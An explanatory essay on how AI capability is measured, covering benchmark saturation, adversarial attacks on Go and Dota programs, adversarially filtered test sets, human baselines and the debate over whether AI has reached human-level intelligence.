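Testers can avoid the need for known answers by using unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI selected unsolved problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as new ideas. No developer can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist, and people can usually check a mathematical solution once someone finds it. The problems can also be harder than any the question writers could solve themselves.

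AI has solved some famous problems. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Leaked answers can't explain such a result, so it is better evidence of ability than any score on a fixed test.

Results on open problems are hard to turn into a measurement. Nobody knows how difficult an open problem is until someone solves it, and some remain open mainly because few people have tried. A system that solves none of them might be just short of the required ability or far below it. Each problem is also a proper test only once, since later models can learn the published solution. Even before that, a model may find help in older work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by using a forgotten 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the work. Open problems can therefore show that a system has passed some very high level, but they are poor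 for comparing two systems or tracking steady progress.

### What each reading predicts about the next test

A relativist can argue that intelligence isn't what a benchmark measures, because systems keep mastering one benchmark and then failing the next. ARC Prize itself says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence. Defenders of ability scales reply that a saturated benchmark does measure ability, but only up to a limit. A person who clears every bar at a school sports day has shown real jumping ability, even though nobody knows how high they can jump.

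Both explanations fit the saturation of benchmarks, but they predict different results on the next benchmark. If the old test was too easy to measure the models' full ability, models should keep roughly the same order on a harder test of the same ability, and their scores should be predictable from how far the test's demands exceed their abilities. Models should also improve on it when they improve elsewhere, even if no developer has trained for it. If the old scores reflected only skill at those particular tasks, the order should change much more, and scores should rise mainly after developers start working on the new test.

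The fall from near-saturation on ARC-AGI-2 to below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 seems to support the relativist, but a test that covers only a narrow range of difficulty could produce the same fall, because a system 5 units below the test's difficulty would also score below 1%. The rapid rise in scores afterwards is more informative. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, although exploring a wordless game and solving a research problem in number theory have little content in common. That suggests an ability that applies to both, unless OpenAI worked on each separately.

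GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on two difficult tests, but noze points out that in the tables OpenAI published with the model, it came fourth on a broad index of capability and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If a single ability determined all these scores, we would expect the model to lead on every test.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The best evidence would come from models whose training ended before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the test. If these models rank in the same order as on earlier tests, and later models improve on ARC-AGI-4 no faster than on tests that developers ignore, the defenders of scales will have the better case. The relativists will have the better case if later models improve much faster on ARC-AGI-4 than on other tests. But if all the earlier models score close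 to zero, their order will be mostly noise, and ARC-AGI-4 will be no more useful for comparing them than a saturated test.

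## What hostile opponents and deliberately hard questions show

Saturated benchmarks hide the differences between strong systems. Adversarial tests can instead make a very strong system look incompetent, because the tester chooses the opponent or questions to make that particular system fail. In the best-known case, a program that plays Go about as well as a beginner learned to beat one of the world's strongest Go programs.

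### A beginner that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. It learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play versions of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

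The attacker first found a crude trick, which was to get KataGo to pass when passing ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo to stop it passing too early, and the attacker lost every game, so they trained another attacker against the patched version.

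This attack exploits the capture rule in Go, where players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker leaves a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until it is too late, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

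When KataGo examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

A 97.3% win rate would put the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo under Elo's formula. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, the attacker ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The results are intransitive, since the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

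Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other top programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

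### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to make Go programs harder to trick. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The second was to run nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. The third was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it bad at detecting that a long chain of stones closes into a ring.

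The first two defences worked well against old attackers, and the transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original attacker. None of the three held up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
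| After nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Most of the new attackers used variants of the ring. The attacker in the first row instead found a position in which KataGo gives up two stones for no gain and then cannot recover because of the rule against repeating a position. The last row is weak evidence that an attacker needs little training to beat the transformer, because this attacker had more than four times as much training as the transformer. But it does show that changing the network was not enough to remove the weakness.

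The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program searched about 4,000 positions per move. But the arms race seems to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The newest KataGo tested dates from May 2024, so these experiments don't show whether current versions can still be beaten this way.

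### OpenAI Five against the public

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the win did not show whether creative opponents could consistently beat Five. OpenAI knew that such opponents could consistently beat its earlier one-on-one bot, so it let anyone play against Five for four days.

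Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Excluding them, Five won 99.0%. Its 42 losses came against 29 of the 3,193 teams.

According to GamesBeat, one team beat the bots ten times in a row, while only a handful of others won two or three in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that this team consistently used split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack buildings in several places instead of joining one big fight. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a real weakness. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning for the event, so a strategy that worked once would keep working.

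This is a milder case than the one in Go. The 115 players who beat Five had a high average rating, so part of their success was ordinary skill. Nobody showed that beginners could beat Five by split-pushing.

### Tests made of a model's own mistakes

Question writers can do something similar by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. Adversarial NLI, a benchmark built in three rounds, is an early example. For each question, the model must decide whether the second of two statements follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote questions to fool one language model, BERT-Large, in the first round and another, RoBERTa-Large, in the other two.

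This kind of filtering can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers 70% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and model B answers 60%. Both get the same 500 right, A alone gets another 200, B alone gets another 100, and neither gets the last 200. A group of people gets half of the questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

| Questions kept | Number | Model A | Model B | People |
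|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Those A fails | 300 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Those B fails | 400 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Those both fail | 200 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Model A scores highest of the three on the full set but lowest on the test made from its own mistakes. If a test keeps only the questions that both models got wrong, both models score zero, and people appear to have an ability that the models completely lack, even though people scored lowest on the full set. These results can occur even if the questions are not especially hard for people.

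Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better". Model B is an example, since it scores highest on the test filtered by A only because its mistakes differ from A's. Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filter model has already mastered them. A later model could then lose one of those skills without losing any points.

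Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing benchmarks. They used each model in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all 18 on the rest. On one benchmark, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking changed a lot depending on which one was the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when tested on questions it had filtered itself. On Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance in the two rounds designed to fool it, while most other models scored close to chance.

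Filtered tests still contain some information. On two of the four benchmarks, stronger models tended to rank higher even after filtering. Some of the changes in rank on the other two were probably noise, because all the scores had fallen into a narrow band near chance. Filtering is also useful for delaying saturation.

The method also raises the share of bad questions. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which the human labellers had disagreed. The share of questions with wrong answer keys rises in the same way. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and a model knows the true answer to 90% of the questions. It fails 98 of the 980 sound questions, and its answers also fail to match the 20 wrong keys. The filter keeps these 118 questions, so the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to 17%.

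### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. One is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Each question first went to several leading models. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question went forward if at most one model got it right. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers, partly because a question can stump a model without testing advanced knowledge.

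When the exam came out, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Four models that had not been filters scored between 3.0% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design", so the launch results can't show how far models were behind experts. The filter models didn't score zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five will probably fail when the question writer tries it, but still has a 20% chance of answering it correctly on the final test. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small rises near zero as progress.

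Scores have since risen far beyond that. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the best score on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Most of that rise must be real improvement, because making different mistakes from the filter models had earned models such as Grok 2 only a few percent. Comparisons between newer models should also be fairer, since none of them was used to filter the questions. OpenAI's models may be an exception, because four of the six filter models were OpenAI's and later ones might have inherited some of the weaknesses the exam selects for. That could help explain why GPT-6 Astra did worse on this exam than on other tests, but the weaknesses would have had to persist through nearly two years of new models.

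Someone who answered every question on the exam correctly would probably score below 100%. In audits by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers, though disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Live Science says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with Phan and colleagues' audits, which suggest an expert would match the answer key about 85% of the time.

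### Average strength and worst-case strength

One interpretation of these results is that KataGo has high average strength but low worst-case strength. Average strength is how well a system does against a typical range of opponents or questions, while worst-case strength is how well it does against those that suit it least.

A program can fail far more often against an opponent who seeks out its mistakes than in ordinary play. Suppose it misjudges one position in a million and each such mistake loses the game. If it chooses 100 moves in a game, it will meet such a position by chance in about one game in 10,000, which hardly affects its rating. But an opponent who knows how to steer the game towards such positions could win nearly every time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to show this mixture of superhuman performance and surprising errors in the same field.

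Poker researchers measure worst-case strength as exploitability, which depends on the best possible opponent, but nobody can calculate that opponent for a game as large as Go. Tseng and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. Winning 50% never requires more computation than the system's own training, because a copy of the system would win half its games. For KataGo in May 2024, it required at most 9% of its training computation. A better method of attack could lower this figure without any change to KataGo, so the measure is relative to what attackers currently know, just as a rating is relative to the pool of players.

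Bowman and Dahl similarly suggest a competition that compares language models by how hard it is to find valid questions that fool them. This is fairer than a test built from one model's mistakes because each model faces its own attackers.

### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot

Some people would draw a stronger conclusion, that KataGo doesn't understand something basic about Go. Human amateurs readily learn that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, and then recognise such rings in any size or shape. Successive versions of KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those, but kept losing to slightly different rings. This is what we would expect if KataGo had learned a collection of patterns rather than the rule behind them. But this evidence concerns only one concept, and KataGo judges most other positions better than any human does, so it would be odd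 to conclude that it doesn't understand Go at all.

A defender of KataGo can reply that every finite mind has such weaknesses. Magicians and con artists exploit them in people. Some images that researchers altered to fool computers also mislead people who see them only briefly, and Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues on subtle alterations that also influence human perception. The attackers could also practise as often as they liked against an opponent that never learned, an advantage no one has had against a human champion. If a grandmaster forgot every game as soon as it ended, a patient opponent might eventually find a trick that always worked.

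The attackers' unlimited practice explains how they found the trick, but not why it works so widely. The Go expert used it without machine assistance, and other people have since used it to beat several top programs. Extra time also helps KataGo less than it seems to help people with altered images. Someone who misreads an image at a glance can usually correct the mistake by looking again. When Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine a billion continuations in each of five positions where it had made a losing move, it still chose a losing move every time.

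Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that fits this intuition. They call a system human-robust if an observer who knows everything could never improve its results by handing some of its decisions to an ordinary skilled person. KataGo fails, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring. A program that lost only to brilliant play would pass, even if it lost often. The standard separates mistakes that people would also make from those they wouldn't, but it compares people with the machine only at the machine's weak points. Human players might fail the reverse test just as badly, since KataGo could take over from a professional at many points and do better.

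### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair experiment would expose people and programs to the same kind of attack, with a fixed number of practice games for each attacker. Because a human professional would keep learning during practice, the attackers would practise against a program trained to imitate that professional and then try their best tricks on the person. When a trick worked, the researchers would show the target a few of the lost games and let the attackers search for a new variant.

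If all finite minds share these weaknesses, attackers should be able to find tricks that beat professionals with similar effort, and professionals should keep losing to new variants. If KataGo instead lacks a concept that people have, professionals should avoid every variant after one or two losses, while KataGo would need new training for each one. If attackers found no trick that works on professionals, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have found weaknesses in the imitation of a professional that the real player doesn't share.

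Researchers could test whether average and worst-case strength are separate without using human players. They would attack a series of programs with steadily higher Elo ratings, using the same method and the same limit on effort each time. If the effort needed for a successful attack rose in step with the ratings, one number could serve as a rough guide to both kinds of strength. If it hardly changed, or rose only when developers trained specifically against attacks, a buyer who expects hostile opponents would need a separate measure of worst-case strength.

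## Comparing AI systems with humans

An AI system can score above one group of people and below another on the same questions. The result can also change with the choice of questions and with how much time, practice and help each side gets. "Human level" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the people, the tasks and the conditions. Psychologists who study animals faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they compare species that differ in how they perceive and move and in what motivates them.

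### Pigeons that needed a different test

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews how the idea has fared. Macphail attributed the apparent differences to contextual variables, which are factors other than intellect that affect performance. An animal may do badly because it isn't hungry, doesn't like the reward or can't see the test pictures properly.

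One test in their review checks whether animals have a concept of "same". The experimenter shows an animal a sample picture and two others, and rewards it for choosing the one that matches the sample. An animal that has learned the general rule should do well with new pictures almost immediately, while one that has memorised particular arrangements should have to start again. Monkeys passed this test, and in most early studies pigeons failed it or gave unconvincing results.

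Later experimenters made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the other pictures appeared, which discouraged the birds from treating the sample and the other pictures as one pattern. They also trained the birds with three pictures instead of two. This raised the number of possible arrangements from 4, few enough for a pigeon to memorise, to 12. With both changes, the pigeons did as well with new pictures as the monkeys had and, like the monkeys, failed when both new pictures were shapes.

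Colombo and Scarf conclude that the species they reviewed have the same kinds of ability, but that testers have to adjust the conditions much more for some species than for others. That difference may be important, because an animal that applies a rule only after 20 pecks will probably use it in fewer situations than one that needs no such help.

Macphail's hypothesis is also very hard to refute. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to it but admits that refuting it may be impossible, because a defender can always suspect that another test condition was unsuitable. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that recent work on birds shows real differences in intelligence between species. People who blame the test whenever a machine fails can make their own view just as hard to refute. The pigeon researchers avoided this by naming the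 condition they suspected, changing it, and checking whether the failure went away.

### A chimpanzee against nine students

Animals sometimes outperform humans on a test, and people then look for conditions that were unfair to the humans. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) flashed five numerals on a touch screen and then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 attempts. In the hardest condition, the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, got about 79% of these trials right, and none of the nine university students came close.

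Inoue and Matsuzawa tested young chimpanzees and human adults with the same apparatus and procedure, and concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals. But the chimpanzees had more practice. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one session, and the chimpanzees had also spent a long time on similar tasks with numerals. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both became as accurate as the chimpanzee Ayumu. This shows that humans can reach that accuracy, but two people are too few to show how many could.

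The choice of chimpanzee also mattered. Ayumu was the best of the three young chimpanzees, but his mother Ai, the best of the three adults, did worse than the average student.

Some evidence still favours the chimpanzees. From the first session, Ayumu did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650, whereas the students got worse as the time shortened. In 2009 Matsuzawa reported chimpanzees getting eight numerals right about 80% of the time, a harder task than any the two practised people had matched. Whether Ayumu or the students had the better memory therefore depends partly on whether we are asking what people can do on a first attempt or what they could learn to do. The same question arises when we compare AI models with people, because the models have usually read vast numbers of exam questions, while the people may be seeing the format for the first time.

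### Three rules for a fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance to AI. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. Firestone wants researchers to rule out similar limits on performance before concluding that a machine lacks a competence people have. He draws three rules from studies of programs that recognise images.

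The first rule is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program label a cat as a dog. But the program works directly on the digital file, while people see the picture on a screen, through imperfect eyes. When researchers gave programs a simulated human retina and looked for changes that would fool them, the changes they found were visible to people. The altered cats had doglike features, and people who saw them briefly tended to call them dogs too.

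Researchers should also try testing people under the same limitations as machines. Some programs, which had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "none of these", confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". This seemed absurd, but when Firestone and a colleague gave people the same patterns and a choice of labels from the list, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

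The third rule is to let each side do the version of the task that suits it. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a certain size. Programs show the same sharp drop when the patches are chosen by testing programs. In earlier work, programs seemed to get worse only gradually, and some researchers took this as a deep difference from people, but they had chosen the patches by testing people.

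A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between humans and machines. In a study that Firestone describes, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Giving the networks human limitations could hardly have helped them, and humans and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone accepts that the difference was real. The study tested only one kind of network, though, and we can infer little from it about what later systems can do.

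His rules also help interpret newer results. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products, so much of the original gap between the model and people came from leaving those settings off. The remaining gap is better evidence of something the model couldn't do.

Critics can also overestimate humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, a bias in which people score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers can guard against this by giving real people the same test and reporting their score as a human baseline.

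### Which humans sat the test

Human baselines for the same benchmark can differ greatly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published baselines, including some for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition mathematics).

| Benchmark | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists in each question's field, recruited by the test's designers | 81% |
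| GPQA Diamond | Specialists recruited by OpenAI | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with similar training in other fields | 22% |
| MATH | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| MATH | One doctoral student in computer science | 40% |

A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond is above expert level by one of these baselines and below it by another. The specialists from other fields scored slightly below random guessing. Other baselines in the collection come from nine people or three volunteers, and the expert score for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, is an estimate by its creators.

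The same problem arises with ordinary language skills. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people and language models whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Native speakers recruited online got about 69% right, whether or not they described themselves as experts in English. Local students who spoke English as a second language got 81%, probably because they paid more attention or understood the task better. A model that got 75% would do better than the native speakers but worse than the students.

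Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found widespread weaknesses in human baselines. Researchers often used small groups of whoever was available, gave people and models different sets of questions, and didn't report how uncertain the human scores were. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

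Even expensive studies can have little human data. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of judgment on business decisions, had ideal answers from experts for only 33 of its 413 questions, and acknowledges that this makes some results harder to interpret. If each answer were either right or wrong, luck alone would typically move a score near 50% on 33 questions by about 9 percentage points.

Researchers could fix some of this by reporting more detail. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI can do in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part, what qualified them, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. They should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. These details let readers see what "human" meant in a comparison, though they don't improve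 a bad baseline.

### How much time each side gets

The time limit can also determine whether AI systems or humans score higher. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which gave AI agents and human experts the same research-engineering tasks in machine learning. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the humans gained more from extra time and scored higher when both had eight. A headline reporting only one of these results could be true but very misleading.

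AI agents can now work productively for much longer than they used to. METR's time horizons had grown to about a human work week by late 2026, though these don't measure how well agents would do in a given number of hours. Still, it would be surprising if people could overtake the best agents within eight hours on tasks that a computer can mark.

Researchers have therefore moved on to abilities that are harder to score. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with people on research taste, roughly the judgment needed to decide which experiments to run. Twenty-four researchers with directly relevant experience took part, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit.

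These experts are much stronger opponents than a few students or online volunteers, but the baseline uses only the best attempt at each task. If two equally good experts try a task and their results follow a bell curve, the better result will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above either expert's average. A system that only matches this baseline is therefore better than a typical expert in the group.

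The experts could also use an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This is sensible for a test of judgment, because it prevents someone with a good idea from scoring badly due to slow typing or a programming error. But it means the score measures the performance of a person working with an AI, so testing whether AI could replace the whole researcher would require a different comparison.

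### A scale anchored to everyone alive

Romero and colleagues try to replace all these local baselines with one reference group, the world population. They start with questions with known human success rates. Some come from PISA and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren, and others from reasoning tests taken by mostly young internet users or by middle-aged and older people in Britain. A language model then rates the demands of each question using the ADeLe rubrics.

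The researchers then give a language model the question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate, and ask it to estimate how many people in the world would get it right. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in the PISA sample could work out a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his pace. The estimate for the world has to account for the many adults who never learned this kind of mathematics and the many who learned it but have forgotten it.

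The estimated share of people who succeed, p, is then converted to a level of difficulty L:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. The ADeLe rubrics were meant to have roughly this base for every kind of demand. Romero and colleagues checked this by comparing the rubric levels with the estimated success rates, and found that the base varies greatly between kinds of demand. The last column below, calculated from their bases, gives the factor by which the share of people who succeed should fall between level 1 and level 5.

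| Demand | Base | Fall from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 7 |

If these figures are right, a system at level 5 for both knowledge and comprehension is much further beyond most people in knowledge than in comprehension, a difference the original profile doesn't show. However, the questions are mostly at school level, so there are few at the top of each scale. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions with higher ratings were easier for people, probably because there were so few of them. A base close to 1 may therefore mean that the rubric doesn't track what people find hard, rather than that even its hardest questions are easy.

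### How good the extrapolation is

Romero and colleagues tested the language models on a smaller version of the same problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger test-takers, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. They knew the true rate, so they could measure the model's error and compare it with the error from assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup.

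| Test | Average error with a language model | Correlation with the true rates | Average error when doing nothing | Correlation when doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning) | 3–4 points | 0.92–0.98 | 7 points | 0.95 |
| TIMSS (school subjects) | 12–16 points | 0.53–0.71 | 13 points | 0.83 |

On the reasoning questions, the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, even the best model's estimates were a poorer guide to which questions were hard than the unadjusted figures. Results also varied by country, with a correlation of about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02, practically zero, in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

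Most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method works best, which is a problem because the method is supposed to correct for unrepresentative samples. Going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is also a much bigger step than going from part of a sample to the whole. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so there is nothing to check the final estimates against.

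The language models' estimates for that final step also differ widely, which is another reason to find the idea of a common scale more convincing, for now, than the numbers on it. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek's average error on TIMSS is 9 percentage points, and the other four models' are 43 to 45. Because all five were compared with the same values, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each other model's by at least 34 points on average, whether or not those were the right values to use.

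Using everyone alive as the reference group is also open to question. Romero and colleagues point out that this group includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for an AI to reach. They argue that the choice matters less once the scale is fixed, because any group of people can then be placed on it, just as we can measure anyone's foot in units originally based on one person's foot. This argument depends on the units being stable, and so far they are not.

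### Putting pupils and experts on AI scales

Other researchers avoided the extrapolation by placing school pupils on the ADeLe scales. They took 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and imagined a pupil who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of pupils get right and fails all the others, to represent a pupil in roughly the top fifth. Language models overtook this imaginary pupil in 2023 and 2024 on every ability the researchers could compare. Real pupils miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right, so the imaginary pupil is only a rough guide to their ability.

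The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale behind the Epoch index by treating each group as an AI model. With technical and scientific benchmarks, this produced a sensible ranking.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

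Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. But the lab had first removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles. With all 38 included, average people scored higher than experts.

Average people ranked above expert groups because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy but older AI models found hard, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method judges difficulty largely by how AI models do, so it gave average people a great deal of credit for answering questions that people find easy. Most groups had only two to four scores, too few to correct the mistake. When the lab added its own guesses for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people.

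The later version of the index with four abilities handles this better. In late August 2026 it put the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge, but it also put every model since 2023 above them, so the result is less of an achievement than it sounds. The tests reward knowing a little about everything, and even specialists got only 43% on one set of chemistry questions, against 81% for the best model. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed average people but not experts, though in four of the ten runs they hadn't passed average people either.

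### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think this conclusion is straightforward if people use reasonable standards, make fair comparisons and stop favouring their own species.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels, as Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since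 few people reach it either.

We call people intelligent even if they have never won a medal or discovered anything, so we shouldn't require an AI to be perfect or superhuman before calling it generally intelligent. By December 2026 this argument was even stronger, because AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. If such discoveries count as evidence of intelligence in a person, they should also count in a machine.

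But the argument depends on whether success at the higher levels predicts success elsewhere. Among people, it usually does. Somebody who can solve doctoral-level chemistry problems can almost certainly also answer a simple question about what happens when a cup tips over, so an examiner needn't ask. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that AI models often break this pattern. In 2026 the best models still scored slightly below ordinary people on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions on which nine non-specialists averaged 84%. Since a model that succeeds at hard tasks may still fail easy ones, testers have to check the easy ones separately.

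People also fail easy tasks. The native speakers in the pronoun study got almost a third of the questions wrong, so failing some easy tasks can't by itself disqualify a machine. But people and machines fail different easy tasks. We can plan around human mistakes because we have a lifetime's experience of them. We have much less experience with AI mistakes, and they change with each new model.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the choice of tasks instead. They mention the coffee test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They think it shows that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, because people adapt so well to new surroundings. Yet a paralysed person could fail the test without being less intelligent. By Firestone's standard, a fair version would have to separate knowing how to make coffee from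 being physically able to make it. A language model that could direct someone else around the kitchen would pass the part that concerns intelligence.

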